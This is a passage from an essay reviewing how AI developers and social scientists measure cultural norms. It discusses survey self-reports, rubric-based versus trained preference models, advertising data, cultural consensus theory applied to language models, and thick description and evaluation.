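Jerolmack and Khan replied that Vaisey had never observed any behaviour, only the same teenagers' survey answers in 2002 and three years later. In their view, the consistency between those answers is the strongest evidence for a similarity between the two survey situations. A teenager who wants to seem devout could choose the option about God in the first interview and underreport drinking in the second. The answers would then correlate even if devout and other teenagers drank the same amount.

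That objection weakens the evidence but doesn't reverse it. Three years is a long time for teenagers to keep up a pose, and choosing between four ways of making decisions doesn't obviously imply particular answers to later questions about specific acts. Records that the teenagers didn't supply themselves, such as school attendance, would help settle this. The dispute also doesn't support replacing surveys with interviews, because both sides think interviews predict conduct poorly. Jerolmack and Khan recommend watching people in real situations, but concede that the findings are hard to generalise beyond the people observed.

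Vaisey replied in *The "Attitudinal Fallacy" Is a Fallacy* (2014) that researchers need many methods to study culture. Other sociologists also thought the criticism of self-reports went too far, and Cerulo suggested ways to moderate it in *Reassessing the Problem* (2014). Tavory, in *Interviews and Inference* (2020), summarises another reply, that talk is itself a kind of action. This reply has some weight for AI systems, because a chatbot takes part in a culture almost entirely by talking. But a chatbot has to talk as people do to a worried son or an offended aunt, and what people tell an interviewer may be a poor sample of how they talk in those situations.

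Preference comparisons have a weakness too, because annotators can only choose among the replies they are shown. If both replies urge the unhappy student to confront the parents directly, the choice between them won't reveal that the annotator would have gone to an uncle first.

### How much of a preference fits into written rules?

Even if people's choices contain knowledge they can't state, developers may lose it when they turn those choices into written instructions. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this loss in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. They collected 317 million judgments of 2.8 million texts in mathematics, coding, law, academic research, journalism, creative writing and humour. Some were decisions to accept or reject a text, such as an editor's or a peer reviewer's. Others were prizes or other selections of the best work, or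 votes by a community of readers.

From these they built 42 prediction tasks, for instance guessing which stories on a Reddit forum would get many votes. For each task they compared three predictors:

1. A set of computer programs that check features of the text, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests.
2. The programs together with a rubric, a list of written criteria that a language model scores. For stories, one criterion was whether the rhythm holds when the text is read aloud.
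3. A full model, which the researchers trained on the texts and the human judgments themselves, with the scores on the criteria added. It resembles the reward models that developers train on preference data.

Each predictor's score was how often it ranked a text that people had preferred above one they hadn't. Guessing gives 0.5, so only the part above 0.5 counts as skill. On the Reddit stories, the rubric scored 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The rubric therefore captured (0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5), or about 57 per cent, of what the full model learned about readers' preferences.

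In coding, mathematics, journalism and law, rubrics captured at least 85 per cent of the predictable preference, although they missed more than a quarter in some individual coding and mathematics tasks. In humour, creative writing and peer review, they captured between 61 and 85 per cent. The rubric for a large joke forum captured about 85 per cent, even though the researchers had expected jokes to be among the hardest things to put into criteria.

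A rubric could fall short because nobody has thought of the right criteria, so Spangher and colleagues kept adding criteria until new ones stopped helping. They also improved the wording and tried stronger language models as judges, but a gap remained. They then looked for clues unrelated to quality, such as the time of day when someone posted a story. Removing these clues from the Reddit task lowered the full model's score from 0.79 towards an estimated 0.73. At 0.73, the rubric's share would be a little over 70 per cent instead of 57, so the size of the gap depends considerably on how thoroughly researchers clean the data.

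Part of the gap between the full model and the rubric can be put into words. Two people examined texts that the full model rated highly and the rubric did not, and they could often name what those texts had in common, such as clear writing, a twist or a new idea. They found it harder to describe these qualities in more detail. To apply a rule like "Write something surprising," a judge has to know what readers have already seen. Rules about good manners probably have the same difficulty, since "Don't embarrass the parents" is useful only to someone who already knows what would embarrass them.

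The gap also tended to be larger when more people took part in the judgment, with a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks. In peer review, rubrics recovered 64 per cent of what could be predicted about prizes, 61 per cent for acceptance and 58 per cent for citations, which depend on the choices of a whole research community. Spangher and colleagues found no gap for stories that made editors' best-of lists. They connect the overall pattern with Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge. If they are right, written rules should do worst where a norm depends on a great many people, as cultural norms do.

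The same result could arise if a crowd contains several groups with different tastes, each easy to describe, whose combined votes no single rubric fits. The researchers built separate rubrics for different kinds of text in eight tasks, and the gap hardly changed, but this did not separate the voters into groups. They had ratings by identifiable individuals only for peer review, and they accept that they can't distinguish an unstated preference that people share from differences between raters. Calling the remainder culture would require making that distinction.

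Spangher and colleagues measured what a trained model predicts beyond a rubric, and they don't claim that this is tacit knowledge. No expert in any of the fields wrote a rubric for the study. None of the tasks concerned family duty or manners, and none compared societies. The judgments also differed from most preference data. The researchers call them found judgments, because editors and readers made them in the course of their own work or leisure. Annotators give elicited judgments, made because a researcher or company asked for them. Citing older work in psychology, but without testing the idea in their study, Spangher and colleagues suggest that people under observation tend to fall back on preferences they can articulate. If so, an annotator might favour the reply that fits the written guidelines over the one that feels right, and preferences the annotator can't articulate would be missing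 from the data before any training began.

The results are still a warning for developers who write cultural rules for a judge model, as Arif and colleagues did for four countries. In tasks where people chose one text from a group, the rubric and the full model sometimes picked different ones. When they disagreed about which paper would be highly cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the rubric. The researchers then used both methods to rank new stories written by language models. The rubric rewarded rising action, payoff and dialogue, while the full model gave more weight to rhythm, ambiguity and voice. A judge with a rubric for Pakistan could similarly reward every reply that mentions the elders, even if no Pakistani would mention them that way.

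### Learning from advertisements

Another response to unreliable self-reports is to record what people do instead of asking them. *ALPHA* (Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) trained language models on about 1.5 million advertisements from a public archive run by Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram. The archive shows how each advertisement's audience divided by age, gender and American state. The researchers adjusted these figures for population so that states with many people, such as California, would not seem more interested in every advertisement. They then trained models to predict which group an advertisement would appeal to most, and to rewrite advertisements for a different group or to make them more effective.

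Before training, they checked whether groups that resembled each other in advertising data also gave similar answers to surveys by the American pollster Pew Research Center. The correlation between the two kinds of similarity was 0.87 for pairs of regions and 0.65 for pairs of age and gender groups. This suggests that, for broad groups and common topics, survey answers reflect people's lives more closely than LaPiere's experience might suggest.

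But the archive records who saw an advertisement, not who wanted to see it. Advertisers choose their audiences, so if a company assumes that young women will like its product and pays to reach them, the data will show young women as the interested group whatever they think of it. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that targeting affects who sees an advertisement, but they describe adjusting only for population, so their models may have learned partly what marketers believe about Americans.

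The trained models matched survey answers better than the models they started from. On more than 14,000 Pew questions, a model with 13 billion parameters raised its score for matching the American public's answers from 81.2 to 85.8 out of 100. The researchers also report gains on questions from other countries and on a test with Indian annotators, although all the advertisements were aimed at Americans. They attribute these gains to the diversity of American internet users. The size of the gains is uncertain because the paper's text and table give different figures for these two tests.

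Nearly all of this evidence comes from comparing the models with surveys. The exceptions are a collection of cultural observations from TikTok and Reddit and the test with annotators, but these too are limited to what people could put into words or judge when asked. The tests can show that advertising data contain much of the information in a survey, which would be useful where surveys are expensive or out of date, but not that the data contain anything more. If a model learned something about a group that its members never tell pollsters, its answers would move away from theirs and its score would fall.

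## Is a culture more than the sum of its members' answers?

Even if every respondent understood each question and answered it truthfully, two of the critics' claims would still need an answer. One is holism, the view that the parts of a culture have meaning only together. The other is that culture belongs to groups. These claims are separate, because one person's beliefs can form a closely connected system that nobody else shares, and a group can have a norm that has little to do with its other norms.

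### The same totals in two societies

Imagine that interviewers in two societies, Northland and Southland, ask two yes-or-no questions: should parents pay for their children's degrees, and should parents choose the degree? In both societies, half the respondents say yes to each question, but the societies differ in how people who say yes to one question answer the other.

| Share of respondents | Northland | Southland |
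|---|---|---|
| Parents should pay and choose | 50% | 0% |
| Parents should pay but not choose | 0% | 50% |
| Parents should choose but not pay | 0% | 50% |
| Parents should do neither | 50% | 0% |
| **Total saying parents should pay** | 50% | 50% |
| **Total saying parents should choose** | 50% | 50% |

In Northland, the people who think parents should pay for a degree also think parents should choose it, so a student who drops a degree the parents borrowed for is breaking a bargain. In Southland, the people who think parents should pay also think the child should choose, and the loan gives the parents no say.

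A model could match all four totals by answering yes or no to each question at random, with equal probability. But it would misrepresent both societies, because it would produce each of the four combinations of answers a quarter of the time, and each society contains only two of them.

AI researchers do summarise countries in this way. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) calculates the share of a country's respondents who are in favour on each of a set of survey questions about work, family, religion and other subjects, and uses the list of shares to represent the country's values. Northland and Southland would have the same list, 0.5 and 0.5.

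But the interviewers did record the difference. A survey file contains each respondent's answers to all the questions, so anyone can count how many people said yes to both. Researchers lose this information only when they reduce the file to a separate total for each question. To this extent, holism is an objection to a common way of summarizing survey data rather than to the data themselves.

Researchers can't recover every connection between answers, though. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and a national sample of 1,000 people would have no one in many of them. The same ten questions form only 45 pairs, which a sample of that size can describe well. Studying only pairs would miss a connection that involves three answers, for example if people let parents choose only when the parents pay and the child still lives at home.

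A survey also can't connect an answer to something nobody asked about. Northland's bargain may make sense because children there support their parents in old age. An interviewer could ask about that, but only if someone first suspected that support in old age was relevant to a question about degrees.

### Between groups and within them

Connections between answers can also mislead if researchers find them by comparing countries and then apply them to individuals, an error called the ecological fallacy. The Inglehart–Welzel map, for instance, rests on correlations between national averages, which may not hold among individuals.

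Suppose 80 per cent of people in one country say grown children must care for their parents, and 80 per cent prefer to settle disagreements through an intermediary. In another country, both figures are 20 per cent. The two attitudes are perfectly correlated across the countries, but they could be unrelated within each one. In the first country, 80 per cent of people who accept the duty to parents might prefer an intermediary, and so might 80 per cent of those who reject it.

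If researchers pooled equal samples from both countries, 34 per cent of respondents would say yes to both questions (the average of 64 and 4), compared with the 25 per cent expected if the answers were unrelated. That gives a correlation of 0.36, all of it due to the difference between the countries. A model that learned this correlation might offer an intermediary to every user who mentions duty to their parents. But if it already knew the user's country, the remark about duty would not help it predict whether the user wanted an intermediary.

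Smith and Bond (2019), in *Cultures and Persons*, defend national scores, provided researchers use them at the national level. They cite a review that found 87 significant relationships between individualism–collectivism and other national characteristics, with an average effect size of 0.46. They say researchers cannot use the same scores to predict how individuals within a country will behave.

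The best-known evidence that patterns across cultures can differ from patterns across individuals is a study by Na, Grossmann and colleagues (2010), *Cultural differences are not always reducible to individual differences*. They gave people ten measures of social orientation (whether people see themselves as independent or as embedded in relationships) and ten of cognitive style (whether people attend to single objects or to the whole context). The social measures distinguished between groups. However, Gonzalez (2011), one of the researchers, reports in *If you find a correlation at the cultural level* that the correlations among these measures were negligible, so a person who came out as interdependent on one was little more likely to do so on another. The cognitive measures gave a similar result.

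A small but consistent difference between groups is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose two groups of 400 people differ by 0.3 standard deviations on each of ten measures, and that each person's results are otherwise unrelated to one another. Nearly every measure would show a difference between the group averages, because individual differences largely cancel out in an average. Yet the correlation between any two measures across all 800 people would be only about 0.02.

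*Culture and personality revisited* (Na, Grossmann and colleagues, 2020) provides some evidence that the weak correlations are not due to unreliable measures. The study again found negligible correlations among 233 Americans and 433 Japanese, along with the usual differences between the two countries. When another 485 Americans and Canadians were tested twice, a month apart, each person tended to keep the same profile of high and low results, which would not happen if the measures picked up only noise.

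The 2010 study also covered social classes, but this part of the theory is less secure. Psychologists had expected people from lower classes to see themselves as more interdependent. *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries* mostly found the opposite in self-descriptions, although people from lower classes did have tighter social networks.

The results for countries support the claim that some cultural properties belong to groups. "Interdependent" may describe Japan well but be nearly useless for describing one Japanese person. The differences measured may occur together mainly because of history, and schooling may explain one while housing or wealth explains another. But researchers discovered all this by testing individuals, and the pattern appeared only in the results of the whole sample.

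Another example is tightness, the degree to which a society holds its members to its norms. Smith and Bond describe an index for 68 nations that researchers calculated from the spread of answers to World Values Survey questions. The closer people's answers are to one another, the tighter the index rates their country. Only a group can have such a spread. In a separate study, students in 33 nations answered direct questions about norms, and the two measures relate to other national characteristics in similar ways. This agreement is reassuring because a country where people avoid the ends of the scale would also look tight on the index.

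### Asking about other people

Norms are hard to calculate from private opinions, because a norm consists partly of what people expect of one another. Researchers can instead ask people about those expectations. *Intersubjective Culture* (Chiu, Gelfand and colleagues, 2010) uses "intersubjective" for the values and beliefs that members of a culture think are widespread in it. To measure them, researchers ask respondents how strongly most people in their society would endorse a value, then average the estimates.

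What people believe about their society's values often differs from what they say about their own. Chiu and colleagues report a survey in which most Japanese respondents expected other Japanese to care more about interdependence than independence, but leaned towards independence when describing their own ideal. In another study, Poles and Americans endorsed individualist and collectivist values to the same extent, but Poles expected other Poles to be collectivist and Americans expected other Americans to be individualist. South Koreans thought they were less collectivist than other South Koreans, and Americans thought they were less individualist than other Americans.

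This may partly explain why researchers disagree about Japan. An index of personal values can put Japan close to the United States even while many Japanese people believe their neighbours are collectivist.

Social psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for a related situation, in which most members of a group privately reject a norm but wrongly think the others accept it. Chiu and colleagues cite a 1993 study of male students at Princeton University, who were on average less comfortable with heavy drinking than they believed other students were. The students followed the norm they perceived, and their private attitudes gradually moved towards it.

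A norm can survive like this because nobody gains by breaking it alone. Suppose every relative of the unhappy student privately thinks leaving the degree is reasonable but expects the others to be ashamed. Any relative who speaks up risks a quarrel, so they all keep quiet, and each takes the others' silence as support for the norm. Chiu and colleagues describe such a norm as a Nash equilibrium, a state in which anyone who acts differently while the others carry on as before ends up worse off.

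Some experiments fit this account better than the idea that people have absorbed their culture's values. East Asians tend to give modest estimates of their own performance. In one study, this modesty disappeared when participants could earn money for an accurate estimate, which gave them an acceptable reason to stop being modest. In another, Japanese participants no longer preferred to go along with the majority once the researchers made clear that the choice would have no social consequences.

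Beliefs about others also predict some judgments that personal values do not. In theory, collectivists should give less weight to intention when they blame someone. Chiu and colleagues report that perceived collectivism accounted for the difference between cultures in such judgments, but personal collectivism did not. The same was true of how hurtful people found a neglected duty or a violated right. But in work by the psychologist Ronald Fischer, personal values predicted helping others and acting on one's own initiative, while perceived values predicted conformity and traditional behaviour.

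On this evidence, surveys can capture at least some norms if interviewers ask people what they think their society values. Chiu and colleagues argue that people have conscious access to these beliefs, even if they don't know how they learned them. Their argument covers only the content of widely known norms, so it doesn't apply to patterns that nobody has noticed. They also concede that researchers still need to develop standard measures.

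Sceptics reply that people answer such questions with stereotypes. Chiu and colleagues respond that people's estimates usually match the values built into their society's institutions. This match supports the estimates, but researchers may judge the institutions with the same stereotypes in mind. Expertise may not prevent this, since the cultural psychologists in Talhelm and colleagues' study guessed wrong. The objection matters less when the aim is to measure expectations, because a false belief about the neighbours can affect behaviour as much as a true one. It is serious if researchers treat the estimates as a record of what people privately want.

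*Are Mediterranean Societies “Cultures of Honor?”* found that people in societies where honour values were seen as prevalent thought differently about social life from people in other societies. Neither a person's own values nor their view of the society explained this link, and the paper concludes that the "logic" of honour belongs to groups. Another possibility is that one person's estimate of a norm is a poor measurement of something everybody faces. A man who wrongly thinks his town cares little about honour still has to deal with neighbours who feel insulted. Either way, the average of many people's estimates can be informative about a society even when differences between their estimates explain little.

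The distinction also affects tests that ask a language model how people in a country would answer a survey. A model that had correctly learned what Poles expect of other Poles would score lower because its answers would be more collectivist than Poles' actual answers.

### Estimating a shared answer

People disagree about what their neighbours expect, and some know the local norms better than others. Anthropologists face the same problem when they ask about local knowledge. If villagers disagree about which illnesses are contagious, the anthropologist has no answer key for what the village as a whole believes. In *Culture as Consensus* (1986), Romney, Weller and Batchelder proposed a way to estimate one, called cultural consensus theory. It uses how often people agree with each other to estimate both the shared answers and how well each person knows them.

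In the simplest version, a person's competence is the probability that they know the shared answer to a yes-or-no question. Someone who doesn't know the answer guesses, and is right half the time. Suppose Li, Wang and Chen have answered a long list of such questions.

1. **Correct the agreement for guessing.** Two people always agree when both know the answer, and half the time otherwise. If their competences are *a* and *b*, they agree on a share *ab* + (1 − *ab*)/2 of the questions. Doubling that share and subtracting 1 leaves *ab*. Li and Wang agree on 81.5 per cent of the questions, so their corrected agreement is 0.63. It is 0.45 for Li and Chen, and 0.35 for Wang and Chen.
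2. **Solve for the competences.** Multiplying Li's two figures and dividing by the figure for Wang and Chen leaves the square of Li's competence: 0.63 × 0.45 / 0.35 = 0.81. Li's competence is therefore 0.9, which makes Wang's 0.7 and Chen's 0.5.
3. **Weigh the answers to each question.** On one question, Li says yes and the other two say no. Li gives the shared answer 95 per cent of the time, because Li knows it in 90 per cent of cases and guesses right in half the rest. The figures for Wang and Chen are 85 and 75 per cent. If the shared answer is yes, these replies have a probability of 0.95 × 0.15 × 0.25, or about 0.036. If it is no, the probability is 0.05 × 0.85 × 0.75, or about 0.032.

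If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the odds are now 19 to 17 in favour of yes, because Li outweighs the other two, which both support no.

The method is useful because it needs only a few people. When three people with competences of 0.8 all say yes, the odds in favour of yes are 729 to 1. But this assumes that there is one shared set of answers and that people who don't know an answer make their mistakes independently. If Wang and Chen both learned the same error from one teacher, the calculation would count it twice.

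### Ten language models as informants

Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied a version of cultural consensus theory to the World Values Survey in ten countries. Five have low ethnic diversity (Japan, Armenia, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands) and five have high diversity (Colombia, Mexico, Malaysia, Peru and the United States). They put 146 survey questions from 12 domains, such as religion, migration and corruption, to ten language models. The models, which included GPT-4o and several versions of Llama and Qwen, all dated from 2025 or earlier. Each model was given six differently worded prompts, which produced 60 sets of model answers for each country.

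Most of the survey questions offer more than two options, so Pothugunta and Lalor began with the correlations between people's answers. They extracted the first factor, the single pattern that accounts for the most agreement. A person's competence depends on how closely their answers follow this pattern. The consensus answer to a question is the average answer, weighted by competence.

Pothugunta and Lalor first analysed people and models together. People had the highest average competence in several domains, including migration, political participation and social norms, but some models scored higher than people in others. Pothugunta and Lalor warn that a high score means closeness to the majority pattern, not better cultural knowledge. In *Cultural Normativity Index*, Vader (2025) more accurately calls a person's closeness to the average of their society "normativity".

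They then estimated one consensus from the people and another from the models, and compared them in two ways. Consensus consistency is the share of questions on which the two consensus answers match after rounding. The second measure is the share of variation that the first factor explains among the models minus the share it explains among the people. It is positive when the models agree with one another more than the people do.

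| Domain | Match, low-diversity countries | Match, high-diversity countries | Extra agreement among models, low-diversity | Extra agreement among models, high-diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.121 | 0.228 |
| Religious values | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.176 | 0.167 |
| Science and technology | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.150 | 0.202 |
| Happiness and well-being | 0.36 | 0.44 | −0.305 | −0.031 |

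On corruption, the models usually gave people's consensus answer but agreed with one another more than people did, which Pothugunta and Lalor call consensus inflation. On science and technology, the models agreed with one another, but their answers mostly differed from people's. On happiness in the less diverse countries, the models mostly missed people's consensus answer and agreed with one another much less than people did.

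The domain names make these results look more cultural than they are. The listed happiness questions ask how often the respondent's family has gone without food, medicine, a cash income or safe shelter in the past year, or felt unsafe from crime at home. Most people in the Netherlands probably give similar answers because few have gone hungry. If a model predicts these answers wrongly, it is wrong about living conditions, and the error is only weak evidence of how well it understands Dutch values.

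In the corruption questions, respondents rate how many business executives, journalists, local officials and other groups are corrupt, from none to all. These questions are about the country, and people discuss them constantly, so they come closer to the shared knowledge the theory was built for. The paper lists five of them, so 0.88 would mean 22 matches out of 25 across the five less diverse countries. Some of those matches would be easy to get, because averages on a four-point scale tend to round to "few" or "most".

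The excess agreement is also partly a result of the design. Most of the prompts ask how someone from the country would answer, which encourages a typical reply. The ten models are also not independent sources, because they were trained on overlapping text, and each answered six times. Pothugunta and Lalor analysed the prompts separately and found that the domain still mattered more than the wording. That check deals with the repeated answers, but not with the overlapping training text or the prompts' bias towards typical replies.

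Their formula can also make a divided society look united. Suppose half the respondents answer four questions 1, 4, 1, 4 and the other half answer 4, 1, 4, 1. The first factor explains all the variation, with one half scoring positive and the other negative. The formula drops the sign, so everyone receives full competence, and the consensus answer to every question is 2.5, which nobody gave. Few real samples are this polarised, but a milder split would bias the results in the same direction.

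A deeper problem is that most of the survey's questions about values ask for personal attitudes. A villager who is wrong about whether an illness is contagious lacks a piece of local knowledge, but a Greek can reject the majority's view of religion while knowing that view in detail. The method estimates the typical attitude and treats disagreement with it as incompetence.

A survey would capture a culture better if interviewers asked what most people in a place expect. They could ask residents of Nanjing how a family there would react if a student dropped out of a degree their parents had borrowed money for, and who the student should talk to first. A competence score would then measure how well someone knows the norm, whether or not they approve of it, so a student who is unhappy with the norm might still get one of the highest scores.

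## What does thick description add, and can AI developers use it?

Suppose most people in Nanjing agree that a student who wants to quit a degree should speak to an uncle first. A developer could record that norm correctly without knowing why people choose the uncle. He may have lent the parents money or be the only relative who went to university, or he may be able to bring bad news without anyone having to admit to a quarrel. The survey answer is the same in each case, but a student without an uncle needs different advice depending on the reason. An account that gave the reason would be closer to what Geertz called thick description.

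### The wink and the cockfight

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle explained the difference between thin and thick description with an example of three boys. One has a twitch in his eyelid, another winks at a friend, and a third closes one eye to make fun of the wink. A camera would record the same movement each time, and a thin description would include only that movement. To write a thick description, an observer has to identify the twitch, the wink and the parody, which requires knowing what a wink is and understanding what the boys are doing.

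Geertz brought the term into anthropology. His best-known example is the cockfight in Bali, which Schmer-Galunder retells layer by layer. On the surface, men bet on two birds with metal spurs until one bird kills the other. Some men stake a large part of a year's income on one fight, which looks foolish as a way to make money. Geertz concluded that the betting was about allegiance and saving face. The birds stood for their owners' manhood, and many of the participants were among the most respected men in the community. The fights were also illegal, so attending one was a way of resisting a modernising government.

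A questionnaire could ask one of these men how often he bets, how much, and whether gambling is ever justifiable. His answers would probably make him look reckless. An ethnographer lives among the people for one to three years, takes part in daily life and keeps detailed notes. The ethnographer can record who bets, who stays away and what people say about a man who refuses a bet, as well as habits that the men have never noticed in themselves. The ethnographer can also pursue questions that nobody had thought of when the fieldwork began.

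*Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) treats thickness as a matter of degree, which doesn't depend simply on whether a description uses words or numbers. An interview where someone lists local festivals is thin, while several numbers together may preserve a good deal of context.

### Against the checklist

Orlowski and colleagues think AI developers mostly work from checklists. A typical item is a question about where in Singapore the Merlion statue stands, or a statement that Singaporeans value being on time. The items may well be true, but Orlowski and colleagues object that developers collect them without first saying what a culturally suitable reply would look like, and then call a model aligned if its answers resemble the items in a benchmark. In effect, developers let the data and the model determine what "aligned" means, and don't have to defend that definition.

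Their alternative has three conditions, all of them necessary:

1. The model represents a cultural context of limited scope, chosen for a particular use. "Chinese culture" would be too broad, but how families in Chinese cities decide about education might be manageable.
2. The model can produce "thick outputs", replies that convey what things mean to the people involved as well as getting the facts right. For the unhappy student, such a reply might treat the loan as a sacrifice and not only as a debt.
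3. The reply is anchored in the prompt, which means that it responds to the context and intent in what the user wrote. A student who mentions that the parents can no longer face their relatives has already said what the trouble is.

Orlowski and colleagues conclude that alignment is a property of single interactions, not of models. A reply that suits one user may offend another, so a model's score of 90 per cent on a general benchmark doesn't show that it will respond well to either user.

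This is a good argument against tests that leave out the context, but it doesn't rule out judging a model as a whole. Patients can say which doctor is brusque, even though a doctor's manner also shows only in consultations. Developers could sample real conversations, ask the users whether the replies suited them, and report how often they did. The methods that Orlowski and colleagues recommend, such as feedback from users of different backgrounds and ethnographic study of real use, could produce such figures. Orlowski and colleagues have not tried their proposal on a model, and the third condition looks hard to meet. An ethnographer has a year to learn about a family, whereas a chatbot may have one paragraph and would often need to ask questions before giving advice.

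Linguists have reached a similar view. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, surveyed the limitations reported in 57 papers on culture and language technology. These included covering too few cultures (40 per cent of papers), using categories too coarse to show differences within groups (28 per cent), and relying on data that did not reflect cultural change (12 per cent). Zhou and colleagues argue that these are symptoms of a missing theory, because what people say gets its social meaning from the situation. They cite a study of Asian American high-school students who sometimes spoke in the style of a foreigner. A girl might do this with her immigrant parents to accommodate them, while two classmates might do it to mock somebody. As with the wink, one has to know who is using the style, and with whom, to tell what it means.

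Zhou and colleagues are especially critical of projects that collect cultural facts from online discussion. People write about customs they have noticed, perhaps after a culture shock abroad, so the data leave out whatever nobody remarks on. Their descriptions can also be out of date. People still describe "authentic" Pittsburghers in terms that go back to the city's immigrant working class, although many residents now work in health care or universities. Zhou and colleagues conclude that such projects can only capture stereotypes, in the linguist William Labov's sense of features that people talk about.

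A stereotype in that sense may be true. Even a false one matters if people in Nanjing believe it about their neighbours, but a traveller's post does not influence the families who live there in that way.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers aim for localisation instead of general cultural competence. Developers would specify how the system should behave for a particular application and audience. A recipe service could suggest local substitutes for ingredients. A health chatbot might need to adapt more to its users' medical knowledge than to their nationality. This approach is close to the first condition that Orlowski and colleagues set, and developers can test it now.

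### What 37 people saw in pictures of home

Thick evaluation applies the same idea to judging an AI system's output. Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, tried it with 11 people in Sri Lanka, 11 in Pakistan and 15 in India. Each participant wrote image-generator prompts that combined an identity with a local place or event, such as Punjabi women in front of a particular mosque in Lahore. Participants commented individually on the resulting pictures and then discussed them in a four-hour workshop. The researchers deliberately did not define a "good" representation.

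Participants judged the pictures in five ways:

| Dimension | Example from the workshops |
|---|---|
| Incorrectness | The generator could not produce a correct picture of Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower |
| Missingness | Pictures of Sri Lanka had no post offices, railway stations or beaches |
| Specificity | Saris looked generically northern Indian, although Marathi saris differ |
| Coherence | A new-year scene mixed Tamil clothing with lanterns that looked Chinese |
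| Connotation | Every Pakistani man had a beard, which suggested a Western stereotype |

A thin test is enough for a picture of the Lotus Tower, because there is only one and anybody can compare the picture with a photograph. The other judgments required more local knowledge. One Pakistani participant objected to a picture of women wearing jewellery at the Press Club, because women go there to protest and the women in the picture looked as if they had come for a picnic. Some people could not explain what was wrong and said only that a picture had a certain "vibe".

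They also disagreed about what the pictures should show, and an average rating would have hidden their arguments. In Pakistan, one participant wanted women in traditional clothes because most women in a bazaar dress that way. Another replied that all the pictures showed the same culture and that one of the four could show a modern woman. A Kashmiri participant pointed out that adding women in hijabs, which might count as diversity elsewhere, only repeated the majority where she lived. She wanted to see Muslim women without hijabs and women who weren't Muslim.

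The workshops show what people notice when they aren't limited to a rating scale, but not how much a good questionnaire would have missed, because no comparable group filled one in. Now that participants have identified the five dimensions, a form could ask whether anything is missing from a picture or whether its parts belong together. Qadri and colleagues would still want discussion, because it changed what people thought. In one exchange, a participant described egg-breaking contests at the festival of Nauroz in Skardu, in northern Pakistan, and another had never heard of anyone celebrating it in Lahore or Karachi. The researchers leave open how developers should use such discussions to improve a model.

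### Values with their reasons attached

"Thick" has a second meaning in moral philosophy, where a thick concept both describes and evaluates something. Calling a remark honest describes its content and also praises it, whereas calling it "good", a thin concept, only praises it. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) consider preferences extremely thin in this sense, because a preference only ranks one option above another.

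The ordering contains little information about why people prefer one option to another. In a common model of choice, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(*βU*), where *U* is the option's expected utility and *β* sets how reliably people choose the better one. If *β* is 1 and one of two replies is better by one unit, people choose it with probability *e* / (*e* + 1), or about 73 per cent. Software can infer the one-unit difference from these choices, but it can't infer whether people liked the reply because it was honest or because it was short. Those reasons would lead to different choices if the honest reply were the longer one.

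Tan and colleagues say that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a choice is only a clue to what somebody values. They propose modelling a decision in three stages, in which the person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs the results against each other where possible, and then decides. The unhappy student might judge each plan by honesty, duty and freedom, and find no way to trade duty against freedom. A single utility score can't represent that, because it always makes one plan better or the two exactly equal. Since decisions alone may reveal too little about the standards behind them, Tan and colleagues suggest that language models could supply some of the meaning of words such as "helpful".

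One could also ask people directly. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests, one of them for advice about abortion. Their method works as follows:

1. A chatbot interviews each participant about what matters in answering the request.
2. The result is a "values card", which states what the person would pay attention to when choosing an answer. A value has to matter for its own sake. Somebody choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend needs it to be open, but only the wish for an intimate place counts as a value.
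3. Participants see two cards for the same situation and say which is wiser.
4. Each judgment becomes a link from one card to the wiser one. Together the links form a "moral graph", and the values that people judged wisest rise to the top.

The cards can bring opponents closer together. On abortion, one side might start from a slogan such as "pro-choice", and the other from a rule about following a religious leader. The first side's cards described replies that encourage the person to make her own choice, and the second's described replies that help her find people in her life with more wisdom and experience. A chatbot could do both. Afterwards, 89.1 per cent of participants felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought the graph was fair even if their own value was not voted the wisest. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often rose to the top of the graph, although nobody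 had labelled them experts.

These figures measure approval of the procedure. Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the graph to later work, so they could not show that such a model would give better advice. All the participants were also American. The format may also not be neutral between cultures. For example, someone may follow a religious leader because they believe the leader has authority from God. Restating this as a belief that experienced people give useful perspective makes it easier to reconcile with other values, partly because it changes the belief.

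All three also contributed to *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which presents the moral graph as one of several "thick models of value". These models set rules for what can count as a value and how values relate, much as a grammar limits what counts as a sentence without dictating what people say. When honesty and tact conflict, for example, someone using such a model might look for a broader value, such as respect for the other person, that explains when each should come first.

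Edelman and colleagues think plain written principles are too loose to support such reasoning. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, "be helpful" could justify giving them, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the concepts without the answers. They also warn that after a long dialogue it is hard to tell a user's own values from those the AI system suggested and the user accepted. The moral graph's chatbot interviews could have the same problem. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

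Edelman and colleagues draw on both meanings of "thick", but a record can be thick in only one sense. A card that reads "honour what the parents gave up" contains a reason and a value, but not what counts as doing so in Nanjing, which an ethnographer would have to find out.

### Could language models do the describing?

Ethnographers are scarce, and large organisations rely on numerical data. The political scientist James C. Scott used the word "legible" for what a state can see and process, and Kommers and colleagues say that context has mostly been illegible at that scale. They cite Bronisław Malinowski's account of the Kula, in which Trobriand Islanders crossed dangerous waters in small boats to exchange necklaces and armbands that nobody wore. The exchanges would look pointless in a ledger, because it would omit the standing that the objects gave their holders.

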